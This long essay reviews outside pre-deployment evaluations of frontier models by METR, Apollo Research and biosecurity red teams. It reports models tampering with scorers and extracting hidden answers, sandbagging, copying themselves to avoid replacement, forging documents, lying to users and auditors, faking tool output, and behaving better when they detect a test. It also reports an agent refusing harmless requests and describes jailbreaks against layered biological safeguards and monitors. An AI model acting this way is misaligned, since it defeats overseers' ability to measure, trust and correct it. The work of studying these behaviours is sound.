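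METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, nearly three months after OpenAI had released the text version. According to OpenAI's system card, METR found no significant increase in the model's ability to act on its own compared with GPT-4. METR published its reports on o1-preview (September 2024) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) on the days those models launched. It could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities in the time it had. For GPT-4.5, it tested an earlier checkpoint and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes.

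The table compares METR's main partnership reports since then.

| Model | What METR had | Main result | METR's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days with earlier checkpoints; some of OpenAI's own test results | Horizons of 1h 30m and 1h 15m | Short test with simple scaffolds; more effort would probably raise the scores |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Early checkpoints; reasoning traces; OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Horizon of 2h 17m; slightly better models also unlikely to be catastrophic | Holds only without a dramatic break in the trend |
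| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 10 days from first access to preliminary report; two checkpoints; reasoning traces; checklist answers | Horizon of 2h 42m | METR did not verify OpenAI's answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Final and "railfree" versions, number of days not given; raw chain of thought; answers to a questionnaire | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating | None of the three figures is robust |
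| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 10 business days; five tasks | Consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, according to Anthropic | Preliminary; did not assess alignment or compliance with Anthropic's thresholds |

### o3: hidden ability and hidden cheating

OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's test of o3 and o4-mini in the models' system card and said METR had 15 days. The Decoder reported three weeks, which matches if OpenAI was counting working days. OpenAI also said it had given its outside assessors the final launch candidates, but METR's results came from earlier checkpoints.

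o3's horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes was already higher than METR had projected from past trends, but METR thought the model could do better. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's explanation that it had worked quickly and used only simple scaffolds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, 20 minutes above the figure in the system card. Changes to the tasks may explain some of the difference, so it is not clean evidence of what extra time would have revealed. But METR had expected the score to go up.

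METR also caught o3 cheating. In one task, the agent has to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. Across all tasks, METR detected cheating in about 1% of attempts, and it scored the successful cheats as zero. If it had missed them, it would have overestimated o3's engineering ability.

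Rushed testers will therefore underestimate a model if they don't have time to find the best scaffold, and may overestimate it if they don't have time to read the suspicious runs. Neither mistake is obvious from the final score.

More testing time would not have let METR rule out sandbagging by o3, meaning deliberate underperformance to conceal what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but a sandbagging model would not necessarily reveal it there. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

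### GPT-5: what OpenAI's answers added

METR could examine GPT-5's reasoning traces. It also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things it could not learn from testing. METR (2025) said in a progress report that the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading.

METR used a similar checklist three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or used training that directly pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically. It also said it did not let the model perform security-critical work without some human oversight.

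These answers matter because a low score could mean that the model is weak, that METR used a poor scaffold, or that the model was hiding its ability. Running more tasks can only partly rule out the last two explanations. OpenAI's staff know how they trained the model and how it performs with their own tools, so their answers can make both explanations much less likely.

With this information, METR could also assess future models. It concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which a system obtains the resources it needs to run independently and evades attempts to shut it down. By "incremental", METR meant an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or the tools it could use.

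This was a much more useful conclusion than a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR (2025) later called the assessment "a big step forward". But it relied on answers from the company whose model METR was assessing. METR said it had assumed the answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true and had not independently verified them.

### Ten days in November

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a log of the test. METR received the first checkpoint on 4 November 2025, a version with visible reasoning the next day, and a second checkpoint on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and the final report came out on 19 November.

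METR says it collected the published results after the bug warning, except those it identifies as coming from the early checkpoint. It therefore had two days to produce new results for the preliminary report and a week for the final one. The first eight days were still useful for learning how the model behaved and preparing the tests. But readers who are told that the evaluation took two weeks will probably overestimate how long METR had to test the final model.

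METR nevertheless checked its results carefully. It used an automated monitor to look for cheating in 385 runs, reviewed the 27 it flagged, and judged that 14 involved real cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Seven tasks seemed to be faulty, and leaving them out gave a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own. None of these changes came close to altering its conclusion.

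METR then projected the trend forward on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days earlier. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR rounded this up to 20 hours and still thought a model at that level would be too unreliable to cause either kind of catastrophe. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computing power could break the trend.

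### When the tasks became too easy

By the following summer, METR could no longer measure the best models reliably. On its time horizons page, METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has very few tasks long enough to distinguish between models beyond that point.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still believed the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it prioritized poorly in a more open-ended task. Limited information from Anthropic also suggested that the model was roughly in line with the trend.

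The results for GPT-5.6 Sol later that month were even harder to interpret, because METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it got a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The choice between failure and success thus changed the estimate at least 23-fold, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

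METR instead relied on benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This inference is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a new model could depart from the trend. METR's earlier worst-case forecast is also hard to check against GPT-5.6 Sol, because one of the three estimates is below the 20-hour limit and the other two are far above it.

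In September, METR reversed the roles of its own tests and the company's information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and could see its reasoning, but it ran only a few tests to complement the company's information.

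METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Coding tasks can't answer the second question, because it is about what has happened inside the company. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

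### From months to days

In April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) said the newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI employees or outside testers, and attributed the change to pressure from competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

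City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the newspaper's comparison of six months of testing for GPT-4 with sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework.

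METR's experience partly supports the *Financial Times* account. METR had about two or three weeks with o3, more than "days" but far less than six months. The 2025 and 2026 tests with known dates lasted about as long, so the time does not seem to have kept shrinking after o3. But these windows are close to the minimum METR says it needs, and the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max log shows that much of a window can pass before the tester has a settled version of the model.

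The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI. During those six months, the company was also training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and outside experts worked on it part-time. A test can also be shorter without being worse if it is automated or reuses methods from the previous model, and METR does both. But newer models take longer to test well, because they can attempt longer tasks and cheat in more ways.

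### Does testing before launch come too late?

Three months before the *Financial Times* story, METR had questioned whether AI testing should concentrate on the weeks before a launch. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compared AI testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger begins when a customer uses the product, but a powerful AI model could be dangerous as soon as it exists.

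METR described three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while the company was using it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. All three are already possible by the time a model is tested shortly before launch. Cancelling the launch would not remove the danger of theft, since the company would still have the model.

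METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company. It also wanted them to protect the model from theft, monitor its internal use, publish how they make decisions about risk, and protect whistleblowers. METR still wanted them to test models before release, which it thought was probably necessary to prevent misuse by customers.

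The best support for this argument in METR's own reports comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR about incidents that occurred while the model was in use inside the company, before its public release, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents through its own monitoring and reported them. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade the monitors, and that nobody could check this in a traditional pre-deployment test.

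The other reports contain less evidence of the more dramatic dangers. METR did not conclude that any of these models posed a significant catastrophic risk, and its tests were not designed to show whether someone could steal one. So the argument is mainly about what later tests will miss as models improve, and it does not show that METR tested the earlier models too late to prevent serious harm.

Testing earlier also has a drawback, because the model may still change. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. It thought the model was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research, but it had tested an early snapshot. An early test can inform decisions about internal use, but a later one is still needed to find out whether further training has made the model more capable. Earlier in 2026, METR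 had begun to assess whole companies at intervals. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than testing one model when it launches.

### Effects on launches

None of these reports is known to have changed a launch. OpenAI says outside assessments have helped shape its deployment decisions, but the concrete change it describes is to how it tested gpt-oss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says only that external testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion about AI research.

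METR's conclusions were broadly reassuring each time, so the companies had little reason to change their plans. These cases therefore cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would delay a model after an alarming report.

OpenAI would have had to decide quickly how to respond to METR's findings. Lucas Sato of METR mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August, apparently about GPT-5, which launched six days later. Sato says OpenAI's later review of the public text did not affect METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent its preliminary findings five days before the final report appeared. OpenAI might have been able to add a filter or restrict access in that time, but it could not have retrained the model and given METR another two weeks to test it without postponing the launch.

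## Apollo Research and models that notice the test

After testing a version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised Anthropic in spring 2025 not to deploy it, even inside the company. This conclusion was much more alarming than any of METR's.

Apollo began work in May 2023 and tests models for scheming. Apollo Research (2024) describes an early demonstration, prepared for the 2023 British AI safety summit, in which a language model under pressure deceived its user. Apollo's tests of unreleased models build on this idea.

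### How a scheming test works

Apollo gives a model a goal and places it in a fictional workplace where behaving honestly would keep it from achieving that goal. The model acts as an agent that can open files and run commands. Apollo records what the model does, along with its chain of thought if the developer shares it.

In one scenario, a company has given the model a goal such as advancing renewable energy. While reading the company's files, the model learns that the company will soon replace it with a model that has different priorities. It also discovers that it can access the server that holds the new model's files. A scheming model might copy itself over its successor and deny it if asked, while an honest one would carry on with its task or raise the conflict openly. The company and the new model are both fictional.

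In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on Apollo's work, Meinke calls this kind of behaviour covert subversion, because the model takes a forbidden action and tries to avoid detection. In deferred subversion, the model appears to comply but for the wrong reasons. For example, it may read that the company will remove one of its skills if it scores too well on a test, and then deliberately answer questions wrong.

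A model that never schemes in these tests may be unable to scheme, or it may be able to but not inclined to. The difference matters because a model with the ability might start scheming after further training or under different instructions.

Apollo's test of GPT-4o in August 2024 measured only ability. According to OpenAI, Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. In five of them, the model could succeed only by noticing that it had to modify itself. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about beliefs but poor at applying such reasoning when acting as an agent, so Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo had made only a modest effort to elicit the model's best performance, and a better set-up might have produced higher scores.

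Apollo's later tests measure a mix of a model's ability to scheme and its tendency to do so. Apollo usually runs them both with a strong nudge, which tells the model to achieve its goal and adds "Nothing else matters," and with no nudge, which only states the goal. Apollo originally expected the strong nudge to override a model's own inclinations and so isolate its ability, but it acknowledges in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) that this does not work well. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the second may be equally capable but less willing. Only the sandbagging task, which Apollo can run without giving the model any goal, measures tendency cleanly.

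### o1 and the strongly worded goal

Apollo Research found the first signs of scheming in o1-preview in September 2024. The model sometimes manipulated data to make a misaligned action look more aligned, according to *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's page of findings.

Apollo published a fuller study of six models on 5 December, the day OpenAI released o1. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a summary of the study, reports that o1 was generally the most prone to scheming and GPT-4o the least. When Apollo questioned o1 after it had acted deceptively, o1 lied about its actions in more than 85% of cases, a figure that doesn't measure how often it deceived in the first place.

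The strongly nudged runs show that o1 could scheme, but they are little evidence of how it would treat an ordinary user. Apollo also regarded them as proof of ability. In those runs the model was told that nothing mattered except its goal, and an agent may reasonably conclude from this that honesty doesn't matter either. But that instruction cannot explain all the results, because several models deliberately underperformed to avoid losing a skill even when Apollo had given them no goal.

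Businesses may also write instructions much like Apollo's. Andon Labs, another outside tester, later had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise profits. Anthropic reports that the model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. In response, Anthropic warned its own customers to be careful about telling the model to maximise one narrow measure of success.

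### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its own assessment of Claude Opus 4, and gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot schemed more proactively than earlier models, and sometimes doubled down on a lie when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

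In the most extreme run, the model worked for a fictional farming company and tried to make the company keep an animal-welfare strategy. It forged a "legally binding" ten-year commitment, with $5 billion in penalties for breaking it and invented approvals from regulators and shareholders. It also drafted a press release, hid copies of itself in files with misleading names, and wrote programs to restore them if anyone deleted them. Apollo Research thought the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, partly because the model had set up a scheduled task incorrectly.

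Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. But because the snapshot schemed so often, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." The British and American institutes had avoided giving such advice about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot obeying harmful system messages too readily. For instance, when a system message cast it as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system messages. It did not think the omission was the only cause, and made several changes to the model's training.

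Anthropic's own tests suggest that the changes helped. In one test, the system message asked the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as older Claude models did.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and an overly obedient model would take that literally. Anthropic pointed out that some scenarios were obviously artificial, with company names like SocialMedia Co. But it accepted that obedience did not explain everything, and called the increase in scheming since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

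Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic believed the model now behaved roughly like its other deployed models, based on similar scenarios of its own. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called not bringing Apollo back "a strange choice". The criticism is fair, because repeating Apollo's tests was the most direct way to find out whether the new training had worked.

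Apollo also tested the released version, and published the results four weeks after the launch. Without the nudge, the model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the strong nudge, its scheming did not change significantly, and it did better on four tests and worse on three. Anthropic's training had therefore reduced scheming for a loosely stated goal, but had made little difference when the model was told that nothing else mattered. Anthropic had been somewhat optimistic in thinking that the model was back in line with the others.

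It is also unclear how much Apollo's warning contributed to the fix. Anthropic says the findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen in the snapshot, so it would probably have retrained the model anyway. But it published Apollo's advice in the system card, which gave the public an outside opinion of a problem that Anthropic might otherwise have been alone in describing.

Apollo was later unsure whether that advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would surround it. In hindsight, it would have recommended that Anthropic investigate the cause and do more safety training before deploying the model, which is close to what Anthropic did.

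### Models begin to notice

By then Apollo also had to repair its scenarios because models were finding mistakes in them. In the replacement scenario, the new model's files were far too small to contain a model. Some models checked the size and concluded that the situation was implausible. Others noticed that the date was wrong. Apollo corrected these details but expected models to keep finding other mistakes.

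A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Evaluators mainly look for this recognition by reading the model's chain of thought, which developers share voluntarily (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo uses the term "verbalised" evaluation awareness for cases where the model writes that it seems to be in a test. In mid-2025, Apollo checked superficially and found that models verbalised this awareness and took it into account in fewer than 1% of cases.

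Apollo ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5 before its August release and found that the model regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but still sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or used tools it had promised never to use.

In September, Apollo found both sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its sandbagging tests, Apollo tells models what depends on their scores. The two findings together are worrying because a model that recognises tests without help might also underperform on tests that don't include this information.

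Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to judge attempts to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents tests the company developed with Apollo and an early method for training models to scheme less. The method considerably reduced scheming in the tests, but Apollo warned that models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. The training could have made the models more honest in general, or only more careful when they suspected a test.

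Meta's Muse Spark, released in 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model often called scenarios "alignment tests" and named Apollo in its reasoning. It also reasoned explicitly that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation.

Meta compared runs of its own tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test with runs in which it didn't. It reported a significant difference on 3 of 20 alignment evaluations, though its detailed comparison covered only 10. On questions that had no answer, the model correctly declined to give one in 82% of the runs that mentioned a test and 57% of the others. When asked about missing images, it made something up in 14% of the runs that mentioned a test and 32% of the others.

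Meta acknowledges that its comparison cannot establish that suspicion improved the model's behaviour. A question may look like a test because it is obviously unanswerable, which would also make it easier to handle correctly.

Muse Spark voiced suspicion of being tested in 17.6% of runs on public tests, compared with 1.0% on tests Meta had kept private. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included material about the public tests, or that the private ones seemed more realistic. The first possibility poses a dilemma for outside testers, because publishing a method lets other researchers check it but may also help future models recognise it.

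Apollo also found that Muse Spark sandbagged 32% of the time in tests that gave it no goal but explained how its score would affect deployment. Apollo could not tell whether evaluation awareness had influenced this result. In Meta's own tests of dangerous biological and chemical abilities, the model almost never voiced awareness of being tested, and Meta kept to its decision to release it.

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

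Apollo had already declined to assess one model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Apollo received early checkpoints of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it was being evaluated.

Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote with Anthropic, it said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

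UK AISI did reach conclusions about Opus 4.6, after three working days with an early snapshot. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising tests. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo used different scenarios, which is probably why it saw the model mention being tested more often.

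*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post, complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's missing assessment as a minor detail when it should have been a serious warning. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic also studied the model's internal workings and monitored early users, and concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. But if Anthropic hired Apollo to catch what its own assessment missed, that assessment could not replace Apollo's. Anthropic could have delayed the release to give Apollo time for the new experiments.

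Apollo deserves credit for declining. It had seen nothing egregious, and could have written a reassuring paragraph that most readers would have accepted.

### Cleaner results from OpenAI's models

Apollo did give verdicts on OpenAI's models, and in 2026 they were mostly reassuring. In March, it reported low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage in a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4. It later found no evidence that GPT-5.5 (April) or GPT-5.6 Sol (July) posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it compared them with.

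These models were not necessarily less able to cause harm. In February, Apollo Research had found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and outperformed the human baselines. The reassuring results for GPT-5.4 were therefore mainly about its tendency to cause harm, which is harder to measure in a model that may recognise the test.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's deferred-subversion tests, according to a passage quoted in *GPT5.5 released*, an online discussion of the launch. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. However, 52% of those runs included a statement from the model that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

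GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo's runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. Such a lie is much less dangerous than an attempt to escape oversight, but customers are much more likely to encounter it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had made METR's estimate of its time horizon unreliable, said it recognised alignment tests in 16% of Apollo's samples. The news site Forkast puts the figure for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 43%. The newer model may have been worse at spotting tests, or it may have spotted them without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI cautioned against taking the drop as good news. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 had become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often.

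### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model deceives someone in 30% of the test runs it doesn't recognise as tests, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the runs, it will deceive in about 15% of all runs, and testers who do 100 runs will almost certainly catch it. If it recognises 99%, the rate falls to 0.3%, and they have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no deception.

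A clean result is still useful evidence when a model recognises some of the tests, but it is very weak evidence when the model recognises nearly all of them. Testers do not know which is the case, because a model may recognise more tests than it says in writing. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness. A cautious scheming model might also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, which would make the results even harder to trust.

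The best defence of scheming tests is that bad results are still informative. A model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well, so testers should take any deception seriously when it happens anyway. The model may be treating an obviously fictional scenario as a game, but investigators can look into that once they have seen the behaviour.

UK AISI's work supports this defence. In one set of tests of whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI says evaluation awareness is one reason to interpret its results cautiously. That caution applies mostly to the Opus 4.7 result, because the other models sabotaged the work whether or not they had noticed the test.

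Apollo also argues for continuing the tests because they reveal behaviour its staff had not thought to look for, such as the forged contract. Staff find it by reading thousands of runs, then design new tests around it. Claude Opus 4 is the strongest example of the tests' usefulness. Apollo's scenarios were artificial and its instructions extreme, but they exposed a real fault that Anthropic's later training reduced.

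A clean result is still not a good reason to release a model. In July 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint would not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants outsiders to examine the training as well, including earlier checkpoints, the behaviour that training rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to do this work itself, but developers would have to reveal much more than they do for an ordinary test. With such access to Claude Opus 4, an outside assessor could have checked the training data and might have found the missing dataset directly.

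## Testing safeguards against biological misuse, 2023 to 2026

Testers of biological safeguards worry about a human attacker who might ask a chatbot for help growing or spreading a dangerous pathogen, whereas Apollo looks for models that might act against their developers' wishes. An AI engineer usually can't judge the chatbot's answer, because a laboratory protocol can look convincing and still fail, and it may be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to a terrorist. Someone who has worked with dangerous viruses can judge much better whether the protocol would work and whether it would get a beginner past a step where most people give up.

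Developers ask these specialists whether the model gives an attacker real help beyond what a search engine offers, and whether the safeguards block that help. The specialists usually measure the help by testing a helpful-only model, which answers any request.

### Anthropic's 150 hours

Anthropic ran an early project of this kind in the first half of 2023. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). They began by defining which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. An attacker needs many correct pieces of information in a row, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model could enable an attack.

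The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public models. They learned how to prompt and jailbreak the model. The project also produced quantitative tests of what the model could do.

Anthropic did not name the experts, but some of them probably came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon told the US Senate in a written statement that Anthropic had approached the firm to red team its models. Gryphon assigned staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, who wrote several dozen questions about critical knowledge.

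The red teamers found that the model could sometimes produce accurate and detailed information at an expert's level, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with using the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but could become a serious risk within two or three years.

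Anthropic changed its training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also added filters to its public model that made it harder to collect a chain of expert-level answers. It said the training changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs but gave no figures, and it considered the detailed findings too sensitive to publish.

The forecast has been fairly accurate, at least in Anthropic's judgement. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest model had given novices some help in a small controlled study, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. By June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

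### How much help ChatGPT agent gave

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company decided to treat the agent as "High" capability in biology, the label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its previous models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI's own rules therefore required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk.

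Six groups of outsiders did most of the specialist testing.

| Testers | What they examined | Access and time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit (8 staff) | Real help | Helpful-only version; about 10 hours of open-ended attack by two virologists | Better than o3 at tasks that require combining many sources |
| Signature Science, a national security contractor | Real help | Version without safeguards | No significant help with designing new threats |
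| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Real help | Helpful-only version; 3 to 5 hours each | Answers close to an expert's; weaker at tasks with many steps |
| 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Safeguards | Pre-release product with early safeguards | 16 of 179 submissions over OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | Safeguards | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
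| UK AISI | Safeguards | Prototypes and confidential information, over four rounds | Seven universal attacks |

SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four of them, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also partly completed a task that involved getting around a control on access to pathogens. But when it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's.

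During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped working through long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. SecureBio may therefore have underestimated the agent's abilities. METR had a similar problem later that year, when OpenAI reported a possible bug partway through a test.

The seven experts thought the agent could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A novice would still need practical skills and good judgement, but the experts worried about a resourceful and persistent one.

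OpenAI also tested novices. A vendor recruited people with scientific backgrounds outside biology, who took two one-hour quizzes, one about a toxin and the other about a bacterium. They could use search engines for both quizzes but the agent for only one. On the toxin quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the bacterium quiz, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

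OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations. By its statistics, if the agent had helped that much, results this low would have occurred about 5% of the time for the toxin and 1% for the bacterium. This is decent evidence against a large effect, but a smaller one could easily have gone undetected. The novices also used the version with safeguards, so the results don't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or its safeguards blocked it.

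OpenAI relied on this result when it judged that users were unlikely to extract dangerous knowledge a little at a time. A one-hour quiz is too short to support that judgment, because OpenAI's own threat model assumes an attacker would need to keep questioning the agent for weeks or months.

### Breaking the agent's safeguards

ChatGPT agent had several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to give only general answers on other risky biology. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, the monitor, which determined whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI could also ban the user's account.

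The 16 network members all had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. Each chose a scoring rubric based on one of the company's threat scenarios and tried to score as high as possible. They were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, single attack methods that defeat the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests.

The testers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had refused a harmless request. Sixteen of the 179, or about 9%, exceeded OpenAI's threshold. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of the sixteen or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

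The specialists' hardest prompts also tested the model's training. The release candidate responded safely to 88% of them without help from the other layers, compared with 78% for the older o4-mini. On a different set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, the new monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material. Attackers look for prompts that defeat both layers at once, so results from people who tried to do that are more informative than combining these two rates, which would put the share of hard prompts getting past both at about 2% if the layers failed independently.

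FAR.AI found three vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Still, it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI did not report a specific fix for the three vulnerabilities.

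UK AISI found the most serious problems, and it had by far the best access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute had access to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitor's chain of thought. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the institute could attack the others separately, and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts.

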